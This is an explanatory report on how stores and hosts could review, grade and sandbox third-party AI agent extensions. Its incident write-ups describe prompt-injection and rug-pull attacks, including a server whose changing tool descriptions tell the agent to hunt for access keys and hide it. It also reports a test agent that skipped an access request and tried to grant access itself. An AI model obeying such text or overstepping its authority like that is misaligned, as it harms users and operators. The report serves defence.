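Salesforce, which sells customer management software, reviews third-party products before listing them in its store, AgentExchange (called AppExchange until 2026). Products still have to pass the security review to get a listing, according to Tekunda's *Salesforce Security Review Checklist*.

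Developers must test the whole product before they submit it. Salesforce's *ISVforce Guide* tells them to use automated scanners and manual tests, to include outside servers, and to explain in writing any warning they consider false. Salesforce's security team then runs its own tests. The written explanations save reviewers time, though reviewers still have to check whether they are true.

Salesforce's *How the AppExchange Security Review Works* gives one to two weeks for the completeness check before testing. Tekunda, a firm that helps developers prepare for the review, puts the total at four to five weeks. It reports a fee of $999 per attempt for paid products, including resubmissions. There is no fee for free products.

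| | Google CASA | Microsoft 365 Certification | Salesforce review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The app and, at AL2, its infrastructure and data storage | The app, its supporting systems and the publisher's security practices | The whole product, including outside servers |
| Assessor | A laboratory on an approved list | Claranet, appointed by Microsoft | Salesforce's security team |
| Price | $675 to $5,400 at TAC Security | Free according to Microsoft, paid according to Claranet | $999 per attempt, or nothing for free products |
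| Duration | One to four weeks at TAC Security | Up to 14 days for documents and usually about 60 for evidence | Four to five weeks |
| Renewal | Every 12 months | Every 12 months | Every year |

### Who pays the assessor

Under CASA, the publisher chooses a laboratory from the list and pays it, so laboratories have a reason to compete on speed and on how likely publishers are to pass. TAC Security, for example, advertises the "Fastest Turn Around Time with 100% Success Rate".

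Strict assessments can still have a perfect success rate, because apps that fail at first can pass after repairs. TAC Security's plans include help fixing vulnerabilities and at least two rounds of retesting. This improves security, but if no app fails in the end, a buyer can't tell a careful publisher from one that needed several attempts. Laboratories should publish how many apps failed the first round and how many withdrew.

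Microsoft appointed Claranet as the assessor, so publishers can't choose a more lenient one. But Claranet has a different conflict of interest. It sells consultancy and penetration testing alongside the assessment, and Microsoft awards the badge on its recommendation. An assessor is less likely to find fault with a system that its own colleagues helped to design.

Developers have objected to paying since Google introduced the requirement. GMass, which makes a Gmail app, argued that Google should cover the cost and predicted that app prices would rise. By 2024 the cost was modest, at least for the middle of CASA's three tiers at the time. In *Casa verification*, a 2024 discussion on a Google developer forum, Romain Vialard reported a discounted price of $540 a year at TAC Security. The discussion also covers Google's decision to end free self-scans for that tier.

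Even a few hundred dollars can deter a volunteer, and the Linux Foundation says developers often pay for certification separately on each platform. Stores could reduce these costs by accepting each other's assessments when the scope and version match.

### When a badge attracts the wrong applicants

A badge that is easy to get can attract untrustworthy applicants, as Edelman argued in a study of website privacy seals. Suppose 50 of a store's 1,000 publishers are dishonest. The store offers an optional badge, and 80% of the dishonest publishers apply because they need the credibility, but only 30% of the honest ones do.

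| Review | Dishonest publishers with the badge | Honest publishers with the badge | Dishonest share with the badge | Dishonest share without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everyone | 40 | 285 | 12.3% | 1.5% |
| Rejects 90% of dishonest applicants | 4 | 285 | 1.4% | 6.5% |

The same publishers applied under both reviews, but the badge is a good sign only under the strict one. Under the lax one, users would do better to avoid extensions that have it.

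A mandatory review also prevents this kind of self-selection, because honest publishers have to apply too. Google's requirement applies to every app that needs certain permissions, and Salesforce's to every product in its store. A store for AI extensions could likewise require an outside assessment for extensions with specific powers, instead of selling a general-purpose badge to anyone who wants one.

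### Store, laboratory or operator

The store is best placed to do the basic review. It sees every submission, can compare new extensions with past attacks, and needs to review each version only once for all its users. But the store benefits from a large catalogue and fast publication, which gives it a reason to approve doubtful cases.

An outside laboratory gains less than the store does from a large catalogue, and it can bring skills the store lacks. But it is independent of the publisher only if the publisher doesn't control its income. The store should therefore collect a flat fee from the publisher, choose the laboratory itself and pay it the same amount whether the extension passes or fails.

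Metere would have operators, or people and systems they authorise, set the verification level before the host starts. The argument for this is strong, because operators suffer the loss if the level is wrong and know what data is at stake, such as the bank details in the finance team's mailbox. But a small team can't read the code of every extension it installs, and thousands of operators would have to repeat the same work.

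Dividing the work is the most practical approach. The store reviews the files and runs the standard tests, a laboratory examines servers that handle private data, and the operator tries the extension on copies of the operator's typical tasks before giving it more freedom. Each should sign only for the part it did, so that an operator who finds a leak knows whose check failed.

### The minimum evidence for "verified"

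The more an extension can do, the more evidence its review should require. An extension needs the items in every row that applies to it, all for the exact version under review.

| If the extension... | Minimum evidence | Claim it supports | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has any powers at all | Confirmed publisher identity, and a named reviewer's record of reading all instructions and scripts | A known party answers for these files, and the reviewer found no unexplained power | When the version changes or the publisher changes its name or owner |
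| Has any powers at all | The developer's test cases and at least as many from the reviewer, with 60 clean runs in total and all traffic recorded | The extension did its stated job and contacted only declared addresses during the tests | When the version or the host's model changes, or after six months |
| Reads private data or outside content | Tests with decoy data and planted instructions | The decoys did not leave, and the hostile text did not redirect the agent, during the tests | When the version or the host's model changes, or after six months |
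| Changes or deletes files or records | Metere's matching test, and a comparison of every action with the declared capabilities | The log accounted for every change during the test, and no action exceeded the declared capabilities | When the version, the host or its model changes, or after six months |
| Sends messages, publishes or pays | 300 clean runs with test accounts, including repeated requests and misleading recipients | The extension used the right recipient, content and amount, and did not act twice | When the version or the host's model changes, or after six months |
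| Passes private data through the publisher's server | An outside assessment of the server and its storage, comparable to CASA AL2, with a penetration test | The server met a stated security standard on the date of the assessment | After 12 months, or when the server starts handling a new kind of data |

The six-month limits are a judgement, since none of these programmes has measured how quickly test results for AI extensions become outdated. The figures of 60 and 300 runs come from the failure-rate formula and give upper limits of about 5% and 1% on the failure rate for tasks like those in the test. These upper limits don't apply to an attacker who can tell when a test is under way.

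Invoice Sorter is an example of the last row. Suppose it processes invoices on the finance team's own computer and contacts Northgate's server only to check its licence. If the recorded traffic supports this, the extension can be verified with the server marked "not checked". If the invoices go through the server, Northgate needs the outside assessment first.

A small publisher who can't afford an assessment can either redesign the extension to keep private data on the user's machine, which also removes a real risk, or leave it unverified and accept tighter limits. The store shouldn't waive the evidence requirement for small publishers, since a leak from a volunteer's server does the same damage as one from a large company's.

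## Keeping the grade tied to the version that was reviewed

Northgate will eventually release Invoice Sorter 1.4.3. If the store attached "verified" to the name "Invoice Sorter", the new version will get the label even though nobody has reviewed its files. Updates routinely change an extension's tools. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a study of how MCP servers develop, found that the latest versions had modified or dropped 54.6% of the servers' original tools.

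An extension's content can change while its name stays the same when the publisher releases an update, an attacker takes over the publisher's account, or a dependency changes. A remote server's behavior can also change without the user downloading anything.

### Updates from the publisher

The npm package postmark-mcp was an MCP server that let agents send mail through the email service Postmark. Koi reports that its first 15 versions worked as described. In September 2025, version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every outgoing message to an address the developer controlled. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package, which impersonated it.

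The developer may have needed only two days to build a clean record. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the upload to 15 September and the backdoor to 17 September. A store that relaxed its checks after a set number of clean versions would have been easy to fool.

Koi estimated that the developer was receiving 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It assumed that about 300 organisations used the package, based on 1,500 downloads a week, but The Hacker News (2025) reports only 1,643 downloads in total. Koi calls its estimate a guess, and the real number could be much lower.

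Urban VPN Proxy, a far more popular browser extension, kept its "Featured" badge through a similar change. Google awards the badge after its staff review an extension. Version 5.5.0, released on 9 July 2025, began collecting users' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and other AI assistants, and browsers installed it automatically. Koi found the same code in seven other listings from the publisher. Together, the eight listings had more than 8 million users, although not all of them will have used an AI assistant.

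The publisher mentioned AI chats in its consent prompt and privacy policy, but people who had installed the extension earlier never saw the new prompt. Urban VPN Proxy still had its badge when Koi published its findings. The badge would have disappeared on 9 July if Google had tied it to the previous version.

### Hijacked accounts

In September 2026, an attacker published three malicious versions of a plugin that gives OpenClaw agents a long-term memory. SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer* reports that these versions contained a program for stealing passwords and access keys. The program ran when OpenClaw started and whenever the agent searched its memory to answer a prompt.

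The releases came from an account that had published legitimate versions before, so a grade attached to the publisher would have covered them. However, they lacked the reference to a source commit that the project's normal release process adds. A store can check for this reference automatically and hold any release that did not go through the project's usual process.

Attackers can also take over the repository a store downloads from. *Plugin4Shell*, by AIR, a company that sells security tools for agents, cites 925 hijacked skills that 134,000 agents were already using.

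### Dependencies that change under a fixed version

Pinning an extension to one version doesn't necessarily pin the packages it installs. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes a server that James Lagermann examined in a lab at the security company Corelight. The configuration named one exact release and never changed, but the server ran with 15 different sets of packages over five weeks. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the ones for encryption and login tokens.

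The project had a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every dependency. The program that launched the server ignored it and fetched current packages from a public registry each time it rebuilt the installation, about every two days. A hijacked package may be available for only minutes or hours, but a server that is rebuilt often has many chances to install one.

Corelight then reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation could also bring in new dependencies without a version change. The sample is small and Corelight chose it, so the share among all servers may differ.

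### Remote servers that change without a download

If an extension uses a remote server, the files on the user's computer may contain little more than a web address, so their hash stays the same even when the publisher changes the server. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) uses the term "rugpull" for a publisher who modifies a server after people have begun to trust it.

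The server's version number doesn't reliably reveal such a change. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated identical calls to 16 servers over 77 days. Seven tools' responses drifted while every server's recorded version stayed the same. Even a harmless difference in responses means that the store's test results no longer describe the tool. Registries don't solve this problem either. According to *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of an MCP registry, the registry records versions of a server's description and address but not of its tool definitions.

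*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a server that at first offered two harmless tools, one to format text and one to summarise it. After the third call from the same user's software, the server returned new tool descriptions and prompts that told the agent to look for access keys and hide this from the user. On 10 August 2026, one GitHub account used 23 pull requests (requests to accept a change) to propose the server or a related script to other projects. No project had merged any of them when Fogel's company, Pillar Security, checked, so the campaign's known reach is small.

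In this case the trigger was in the server's public source code from the start, so a reviewer who read the code could have found it. A scanner that only requested the list of tools would have detected nothing wrong, because it would never have made the three calls needed to set off the trigger. Sixty test runs would have set it off, but an attacker could just as easily set the threshold at a thousand.

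### Pinning a version by its hash

Version pinning is the standard protection against unreviewed changes to files. Docker pins each local MCP server in its catalog to a commit, a snapshot of the source code with its own hash. A label such as "latest" points to whatever is newest, and a developer can move even a numbered tag to different code. Docker therefore rejects any entry without a valid commit hash, and it records the hash in the finished package so users can check it.

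Docker's software checks for newer commits every night. When it finds one, it opens a pull request for that server, and the AI reviewers examine the changes before anyone accepts them. One of their reports covered 23 commits to a toolkit for the payment company Stripe and rated the overall risk medium. Docker also plans regular reviews of the complete code, which could catch problems that the reviewers missed earlier.

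A commit hash identifies the source code, but two builds of the same commit can contain different dependencies if the build doesn't use a lock file. The review record should therefore also include the hash of the finished package.

Corelight tested a full version of this approach on five servers. It pinned each one to a commit, installed it once from a lock file and turned off update checks. The servers started 457 times over the next two weeks, and their package lists always matched the original.

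### Pinning depends on the host

A pin protects users only if the host checks what it has installed. In May 2026, AIR found that four coding agents, Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI, requested the reviewed version of a plugin but never confirmed that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could supply different code, and the host would still report that it had installed the reviewed version.

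AIR named the flaw Plugin4Shell and published it on 17 September, after demonstrating it on all four agents. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) explains that users didn't have to click anything, because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. AIR benefits from the publicity because it sells a plugin marketplace that it says was unaffected, but the fixes from Anthropic and OpenAI support its finding.

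| Vendor | Response by 21 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fixed in Claude Code 2.1.179 |
| OpenAI | Fixed in Codex 0.146.0 |
| Microsoft, which owns GitHub | No fix for Copilot |
| Google | No fix planned, because it is retiring Gemini CLI; it advises users to move to its newer agent, Antigravity |

GitHub replied that its site blocks the misleading names the attack relies on. That is true of plugins stored on GitHub, but the researchers answered that Copilot also accepts plugins from other sites, according to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. Until Microsoft fixes the flaw, operators who use Copilot should allow only plugins stored on GitHub.

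Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes the repair as one line that compares the installed code with the pin and stops if they differ. Stores can't make this check for users because the installation happens inside the host.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI handle updates

Anthropic scans new versions of a plugin's files, while OpenAI scans the tools of a remote server that may change at any time.

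| | Anthropic, plugins | OpenAI, remote MCP servers |
|---|---|---|
| When a check takes place | When the developer's repository changes | Daily, or when the developer asks |
| What a held update affects | The whole new version | The changed tool only |
| What users get in the meantime | The last published version | The earlier approved description, with whatever code the server now runs |
| Whether an update can go live without a person | Yes, under two of the three publishing settings described | Yes, if it passes the automated checks |

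Anthropic's default is to have a reviewer publish each version of a plugin. Under the two alternatives, later versions that pass the checks can go live automatically. If a version fails the security scan, all later versions wait until a reviewer clears the plugin. Other stores should copy this rule, because it stops an attacker from making small changes until one gets through. But a version that goes live without a person reading it should be labelled "scanned", not "verified".

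OpenAI judges each tool separately. Suppose Northgate rewrites the description of its "search mail" tool so that the agent also searches private folders. OpenAI can hold that change and keep showing the model the earlier description, while a harmless change to another tool goes ahead. New tools stay unavailable until they are approved, and changes to a plugin's skills require a new upload.

Freezing the tool descriptions would have blocked part of the attack Fogel found, because the altered descriptions would not have reached the model. But the server could still have put the same instructions in a tool's results.

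A tool's description also doesn't show the code behind it. If a remote mail server began sending blind copies of emails to its owner, as postmark-mcp did, the "send" tool could keep the same name, inputs and description, so the daily scan would miss the change.

A store can learn more by repeating test calls from an ordinary account and comparing the responses. When *ProbeID* simulated a rug pull on 16 tasks, a check of this kind reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%. But it wouldn't detect a server secretly copying data, because the user would still get the same response. A server that handles private data therefore still needs its outside assessment.

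### What each change should trigger

*Agent Skill Security* (2026) treats every update as a new submission that has to pass the store's checks again. This is the right starting point, but fully reviewing every small edit would take time away from riskier changes. The store can scale each review to the risk of the change, as long as the new version stays unverified until its review is done and the old version keeps its grade.

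| What changed | What the store must do before marking the new version verified | Does "trusted" carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of instructions or tool descriptions | Have a person read the changed text in context, and repeat the behaviour tests | Yes |
| Code | Scan the package, have a person read the changed code and whatever depends on it, and repeat the tests | Yes |
| A new or updated dependency | Confirm why the extension needs it, scan that exact package, record its hash and repeat the tests | Yes |
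| A new capability | Repeat the full review, including the comparison of purpose and powers | No, the operator decides again |
| A new owner | Repeat the identity checks and the full review, even if no file has changed, and stop automatic updates until both are complete | No, the operator decides again |

Restrictions should carry over in every case, since a new version is no reason to loosen them.

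The table includes wording changes because an agent acts on the text. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026), which traced the revisions of 3,159 skills, notes that every edit changes what the agent is told. If Northgate shortened "Ask before deleting duplicates" to "Delete duplicates", the edit would look trivial in a list of changes but would remove a safeguard.

Fogel would go further and have the host ask the operator to approve a tool again whenever its definition changes. That makes sense if nobody has reviewed the change. If a reviewer has, asking again would mostly teach people to click "yes", because tools change often. *MCPEvol-Bench* found that 32.5% of the original tools changed in later versions.

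An attacker can also spread a harmful change over several updates that each look harmless. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, calls this gradual behaviour drift. The reviewer should therefore compare a new version with both the previous version and the last one that had a full review.

*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) summarises a study that followed 19,099 remote servers for 89 days, in which the most active 5% made 61% of the changes. Even so, *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) found that using servers' history of changes to choose which ones to recheck leaves too many others unchecked. It recommends tying each approval to the content and also rechecking everything periodically. Comparing hashes takes almost no compute, so a host can do it for every tool definition each time it connects.

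### Grading a bundle by its weakest part

Installing one plugin can bring in several other extensions. Red Hat (2026) describes a chain in which a skill invokes a command, the command calls a script, and the script contacts an MCP server. The user agreed only to the installation, not to the separate parts.

A bundle's finding should therefore be no better than that of its weakest part. Suppose Northgate sells a "Month-End Pack":

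| Part | Finding |
|---|---|
| Invoice Sorter 1.4.2 | Verified |
| Currency Converter 2.0 | Verified |
| Report Uploader 0.9 | Unverified |
| Month-End Pack as a whole | Unverified |

The finance team can still install the first two parts separately, and those parts keep their grades. If Northgate updates one part, the pack needs a new version and a new grade as well.

Bhardwaj's multiplied scores are stricter with long chains than the weakest-part rule. If four skills each score 0.9 and depend on one another in a chain, the first ends up with 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and drops from the top level to the second. Each added part is another thing that can go wrong, but multiplying would also penalise a publisher for splitting the same code into smaller pieces, so the weakest-part rule is easier to justify for a fixed grade.

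The rule sets only an upper limit. Even if a reviewer verified Report Uploader, the pack would still need testing as a whole, because Invoice Sorter reads private mail written by outsiders and Report Uploader sends data out. Errico and colleagues call this combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication the "lethal trifecta". An attacker could send an email that makes the two extensions together leak a file that neither could leak alone.

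Nobody will read all 69 packages under a server like Corelight's, so the store should scan ordinary code libraries and list their exact hashes in the lock file. Any skill, plugin or MCP server in the bundle still needs its own review.

### Urgent security fixes

Holding updates for review also delays fixes. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were older than the versions its launcher would have installed that day, and some of them were important for security.

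Old versions can stay in use for a long time. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes four serious flaws that Glow Labs found in a group of MCP servers abandoned by their developers. One flaw lets hostile text run any command on the user's machine. Nobody had exploited it when the report appeared, but the original project will not fix it. The abandoned packages that Glow Labs counted have been downloaded more than 17.3 million times since July 2025.

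Reviewing every update would also take a lot of work. *Same Name, Different Server* compared 37,160 pairs of consecutive versions from 8,900 servers. At 15 minutes per update, one person would need more than four years of full-time work to review them all. Stores will have to concentrate their reviews on widely used extensions and leave most updates unverified.

A waiting period without a review takes less work and gives other people time to discover a hijacked release. But it wouldn't have helped much with Urban VPN Proxy, which collected conversations for months before Koi reported it.

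For verified extensions, the store should offer a fast review of security fixes. The publisher names the flaw and submits only the changes needed to repair it, with no new capability. A person reads those changes within one working day while software repeats the scans and tests. Lagermann checks a small set of servers for known vulnerabilities every night and updates an affected one the next morning, which suggests that this pace is realistic at that scale.

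An attacker can call a backdoor an urgent fix, so reviewers should move a release marked urgent up the queue but still run the same checks. In the meantime, the operator can switch off the affected tool or stop using the extension. If the work can't wait, the operator can run the new version as unverified, with tighter limits, until the review is finished.

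## Turning a grade into default permissions

To set tighter limits for an unreviewed version such as Invoice Sorter 1.4.3, the host needs a rule that turns a grade into permissions. The safest rule allows an action only if all four of these sets include it:

- the declared capabilities, which are the powers the publisher says the extension needs
- the permission ceiling, which is the most an extension of that grade may do by default
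- the organisation's policy
- the rights of the user the agent is working for

In set notation, where ∩ means "overlap":

Effective permission = declared ∩ ceiling ∩ policy ∩ user's rights

Suppose a clerk on the finance team runs the verified version of an extension, 1.4.2. The team's policy lets the extension read folders named "Invoices" and save to one directory.

| Action | Declared | Ceiling for "verified" | Team policy | Clerk's rights | Result |
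|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the clerk's "Invoices" folder | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read the clerk's other mail | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Blocked |
| Read the director's "Invoices" folder | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Blocked |
| Email a supplier | No | With approval | No | Yes | Blocked |

The publisher writes the declaration, so the host should use it only to narrow access. Northgate gains nothing by declaring more than the ceiling allows, and if it declares too little, its own extension stops working. The login token for an online account can still grant more access than the declaration lists. Anthropic says Claude requests the permissions a connector lists as required, but if the connector lists none, Claude requests those published by the connector's sign-in server, which may be more than the connector needs. The host then has to block the extra access.

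Existing products already combine some of these sets. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* explains that the online service's approval, the login token's permissions and ChatGPT's own action settings are separate checks. An employee may therefore be unable to use an app inside an installed plugin.

If one set allows an action freely and another allows it only with a person's approval, the host should ask for approval.

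### Why a grade never adds access

A review of Invoice Sorter can't show whether the clerk is allowed to read the director's mail. Under the overlap rule, a better grade can remove only one of the four limits.

Hosts break this rule when they let an agent borrow a more powerful account. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an assistant that could file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. The agent skipped the request and tried to grant the access directly. With a shared administrator account, it could have succeeded, and the log would have shown only that an administrator granted the access. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone gets a program to use its privileges for the wrong party.

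The host can't rely on MCP servers to check the user's rights. Huang, Dai and colleagues analysed 6,137 servers in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) and found that 46.4% had missing, cached or reused authorisation. Many of these servers check a login once and then accept later calls from anyone who can reach them. The host should send each call with the current user's token and never reuse one user's login for another.

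Microsoft is building a similar limit into its products. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026), Dynamic Permissions gives an agent only the authority its approved task needs, and organisation-wide policies stop the agent from getting authority its user lacks.

### The permission matrix

Each cell below is a maximum, which the other three sets may reduce. "Ask" means that a person approves each action.

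| Power | Unverified | Verified | Restricted | Trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading public data | Listed sites | Declared sites | Sites named in the restriction | Declared sites |
| Reading private data | Items the user picks, with the network closed | Declared folders and accounts | Named folders and accounts | Declared folders and accounts |
| Reversible writes | Its own scratch folder | Declared locations | Named locations | Declared locations |
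| Irreversible actions | No | Ask | Ask, and only for named actions | Ask, except for types the operator has approved in advance |
| Outbound network access | Listed addresses, in sessions without private data | Declared addresses | Named addresses | Declared addresses |
| Running code | Sandbox | Sandbox with declared access | Sandbox with named access | Sandbox with declared access, or outside it by recorded exception |
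| Handling secrets | No | The host uses the key for it | The host uses named keys for it | The host uses the key for it, or hands it over by recorded exception |

A restricted extension never gets more permissions than its finding allows. If it is unverified, it also stays within the "unverified" column. A verified payments connector may be allowed only to make payments with approval.

### The contested cells

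An unverified extension can have access to private data or the network, but not both in the same session. Letting the user pick individual items limits the possible loss to those items, and blocking network access removes the obvious way to send them out. Banning unverified extensions from all private data would be simpler, but people who need one would then be tempted to switch the limits off.

The network rule covers public data too, because even reading a web page sends data out. An agent can put stolen text in the web address it requests, and the site's owner can then read that text in the server log.

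Verified extensions still need approval for irreversible actions because an extension can complete 300 runs without a failure and still have a failure rate of about 1%. At that rate, an agent that sends 200 emails a month would send about two wrong ones.

Trusted extensions get no wider network access than verified ones. A publisher with a good reason to contact a new address can declare it, and an attacker who hijacks a trusted extension will usually want to contact an undeclared one.

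Operators will be most tempted to relax the rule for secrets, since handing over an access key is often the quickest way to get a tool working. Kovalsky, in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, describes an attack involving Drift, an AI sales chat agent that many companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts. In August 2025, attackers stole Drift's login tokens and used them to take data from more than 700 organisations. A "trusted" grade on Drift would have made no difference, because the attackers used the tokens directly. If an extension never holds the key, a thief can't steal it from the extension. The host then becomes the target, so its keys should also expire quickly and allow only what the task requires.

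### What older schemes teach

Internet Explorer 4, released in 1997, sorted websites into security zones such as "Trusted sites" and "Restricted sites" and gave each zone its own permissions. Attackers looked for ways to run their pages in a more privileged zone, especially the one for files on the user's own computer, which Microsoft locked down in 2004. Because permissions depended on where content appeared to come from, an attacker who could fake or change that location also gained its permissions. Tying a grade to a hash avoids this problem for files, but not for text that an extension fetches.

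Code access security, part of Microsoft's .NET platform from 2002, came closer to the overlap rule. It based permissions on evidence such as the code's origin and signature, and granted only those that the organisation, machine and user policies all allowed. It also checked every caller in a chain, so that untrusted code couldn't get a trusted library to act for it. However, administrators found the policies hard to manage, and programs that worked from a local disk failed when run from a network drive. Microsoft relaxed the network rule in 2008 and switched off the machine-wide policy by default in 2010. It now advises developers not to treat the system as a security boundary and to isolate code through the operating system instead. A scheme for AI extensions should therefore have few levels and enforce them outside the extension's own process.

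Android 13, released in 2022, introduced restricted settings. An app from outside a store couldn't read notifications or use the accessibility service, which can control the whole screen, until the user lifted the block in the settings. Malware authors then wrote installers that used the same installation method as app stores, so Android treated the malware as a store app. The host of an AI extension should therefore look for a review record and ignore how the extension was installed.

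### What OpenAI's defaults follow

In ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, OpenAI enables a selected set of apps and generally leaves new ones off until an administrator turns them on. In ChatGPT Business, apps are on by default. The same difference applies to ChatGPT's actions for Google Docs, Sheets and Slides. The app is identical in both cases, so the default depends on the customer's plan rather than on any finding about the app.

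Customers can also connect their own or someone else's MCP server as a custom app, which OpenAI labels "not verified by OpenAI". According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, whoever adds the server must acknowledge a risk warning, and only administrators and owners can publish it to colleagues. Once published, it can write as well as read. The lack of verification therefore affects who may introduce the app more than what the app may do. OpenAI makes custom servers read-only for individual Pro subscribers and in its deep research feature, but those limits depend on the plan and the feature rather than on whether OpenAI has verified the server.

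The controls on newly added actions come closer to a grade. For a custom server, ChatGPT keeps a frozen copy of the tool list that the administrator approved. New tools stay off, and an Enterprise administrator sees changed tools compared with their old versions. But calls can fail when the server changes, and OpenAI doesn't alert the administrator. For other apps with configurable actions, administrators can enable all new actions, only read actions, or none.

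A host that enables only new read actions is basing permissions on the type of tool. This is reasonable for a reviewed app, but a new read action from an unknown publisher might give the extension access to the whole mailbox. The host should use the grade to decide which mail the extension can reach before considering whether the tool reads or writes.

### How Windows treats agent connectors

Windows keeps a registry of agent connectors, which are packaged MCP servers that agents on the computer can find and use. Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) describes the default policy, which exposes only servers that are properly packaged and signed, declare their capabilities and can run in containment. A second policy for developers relaxes these checks, and administrators can choose between the two for groups of machines.

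A contained connector runs under a separate account in a separate Windows session. According to Microsoft's technical documentation for the preview, it can't reach the user's files, credentials or open windows unless the user grants file access. It can use the internet and run programs within its own session. The same limits apply to the connectors Microsoft supplies with Windows. The default permissions therefore depend on how a connector is packaged, so an unknown company's signed connector starts with the same access as Microsoft's own.

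Giving every connector the same small set of starting permissions is safer than trusting them all, but two details conflict with the matrix. Internet access is open from the start, so a connector that gets access to files can also send them out. Windows also grants file access to the host application instead of the individual connector. If the clerk allows file access for Invoice Sorter, every other MCP server that the same application uses can read the files too. Operators should run unverified connectors from a separate application until Microsoft changes this.

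| Default | What it follows |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: new apps off in Enterprise and Edu, on in Business | The customer's plan |
| OpenAI: new tools on a custom server stay off | Where the app came from |
| OpenAI: the option to enable only new read actions | The type of tool |
| Windows: packaged connectors run in containment | The packaging |
| Anthropic: the same access for every connector the user connects | Neither the grade nor the type of tool |
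| ClawHub: a warning or a block at installation | The scan verdict |

ClawHub's default follows a grade most directly, but only at installation. The verdict doesn't limit what a skill can do afterwards.

### Enforcing the declared capabilities

Software must enforce a declaration by blocking everything it doesn't list. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system for MCP servers. Each server comes with a manifest file that lists general capabilities, such as reading files or using the network. When the server starts, the user turns these into exact permissions, for example one directory or one web address. The server then runs in a Docker container that starts with no privileges and receives only what the user approved. If an agent requests something outside the manifest, the system stops the server.

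Most existing servers have no manifest, so the researchers had a language model write manifests for 296 popular servers from their code. According to these manifests, 83.1% of the servers need outgoing network access, 79.6% read environment variables (which often hold access keys), and 74.1% read files. Many popular servers therefore need a combination of permissions that the matrix denies to unverified extensions.

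The researchers asked developers to check 96 of the manifests. Of the 21 who gave a clear verdict, 17 accepted theirs as correct. The reported accuracy of 80.9% is based on only those 21 verdicts, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 95%. In a separate check, 28 of 48 generated manifests exactly matched ones the researchers had written by hand. Of the 29 differences in the rest, 23 were capabilities that the model had left out. Omissions are the better kind of mistake because they break the server but don't expose the user.

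AgentBound fully stopped attacks involving eight of 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It failed against five, and the result for the last depended on the method of attack. It delayed a server's start by up to about 0.4 seconds and each later operation by less than a millisecond, so speed isn't a good reason to leave containment off.

The container installs the server's package before it closes the network, so a malicious installation script might send out any data already in the container. Before a store adopts the system, the host needs to be changed to install the package in an empty container and add the user's files and keys only after closing the network.

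Microsoft now offers similar containment for Windows. ilSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* dates the general release of Microsoft Execution Containers to 7 October 2026. Developers declare the files and network addresses that an agent or plugin needs, and the agent can't change that policy. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* describes a learning mode that blocks undeclared access and records each attempt, so developers can see what they forgot to declare. A permissive mode records the attempts but allows them, so testers should use it only with decoy data. Microsoft also plans to let administrators impose their own limits regardless of what developers declare, which would add the organisation's policy to the overlap.

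### Limiting the tools on a remote server

A container on the user's machine can't confine a remote server, but the host can decide which of the server's tools to call and what data to send it. In Metere's attested admission scheme, the signed statement gives the server a clearance on a ranked scale such as public, internal, confidential and restricted. The host refuses to connect if the server's rank is below the level the task requires.

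Once a server is admitted, the agent can use only the tools on a closed list that the host keeps for that server. The host refuses calls to any other tool before anything reaches the network, even if the server advertises it. For Google's Gmail server, Metere's list includes searching threads and creating drafts but not deleting mail, so an injected instruction to delete all mail would fail.

Metere had a language model generate 27,025 different tool names meant to get around the list, and the host refused them all. It also rejected 14,378 forged statements. The host accepts only exact matches and valid signatures, so the results mainly show that the program works as designed. They don't cover the harder problem of a permitted tool being given harmful inputs, such as a draft addressed to the wrong supplier.

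The scheme also has a warning-only mode, in which the host can continue even if a server fails the check. An operator who relies on the permission matrix should use the mode that refuses the connection.

### Can containment replace review?

CertiK's *Skill Scanning Is Not a Security Boundary* argues that stores rely too heavily on review. Some harmful skills will always get past review, so the host should run every third-party skill in a sandbox by default and enforce permissions for each one. CertiK compares this to Apple, which reviews apps for the App Store and also sandboxes each one. CertiK offers a skill scanner itself, so it isn't simply arguing for its own product.

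CertiK is right that review can't be the only protection, though it accepts that scanning helps sort submissions and catch crude attacks. Containment can't fully replace review either, because a sandbox has to allow whatever the extension needs to do its job.

| Attack | Can containment stop it? | Can review catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| A maps server contacts a hidden address | Yes, the address isn't on the list | Perhaps, but the code disguises the address |
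| postmark-mcp copies every email to its developer | No, the copy travels through the permitted mail service | Yes, if someone reads the added line |
| A clock tool's description redirects payments made with another tool | No, the payment tool is allowed to pay | Yes, the instruction is in the description |
| A server changes its behaviour after the review | Only if it exceeds its permissions | Not until the next review |

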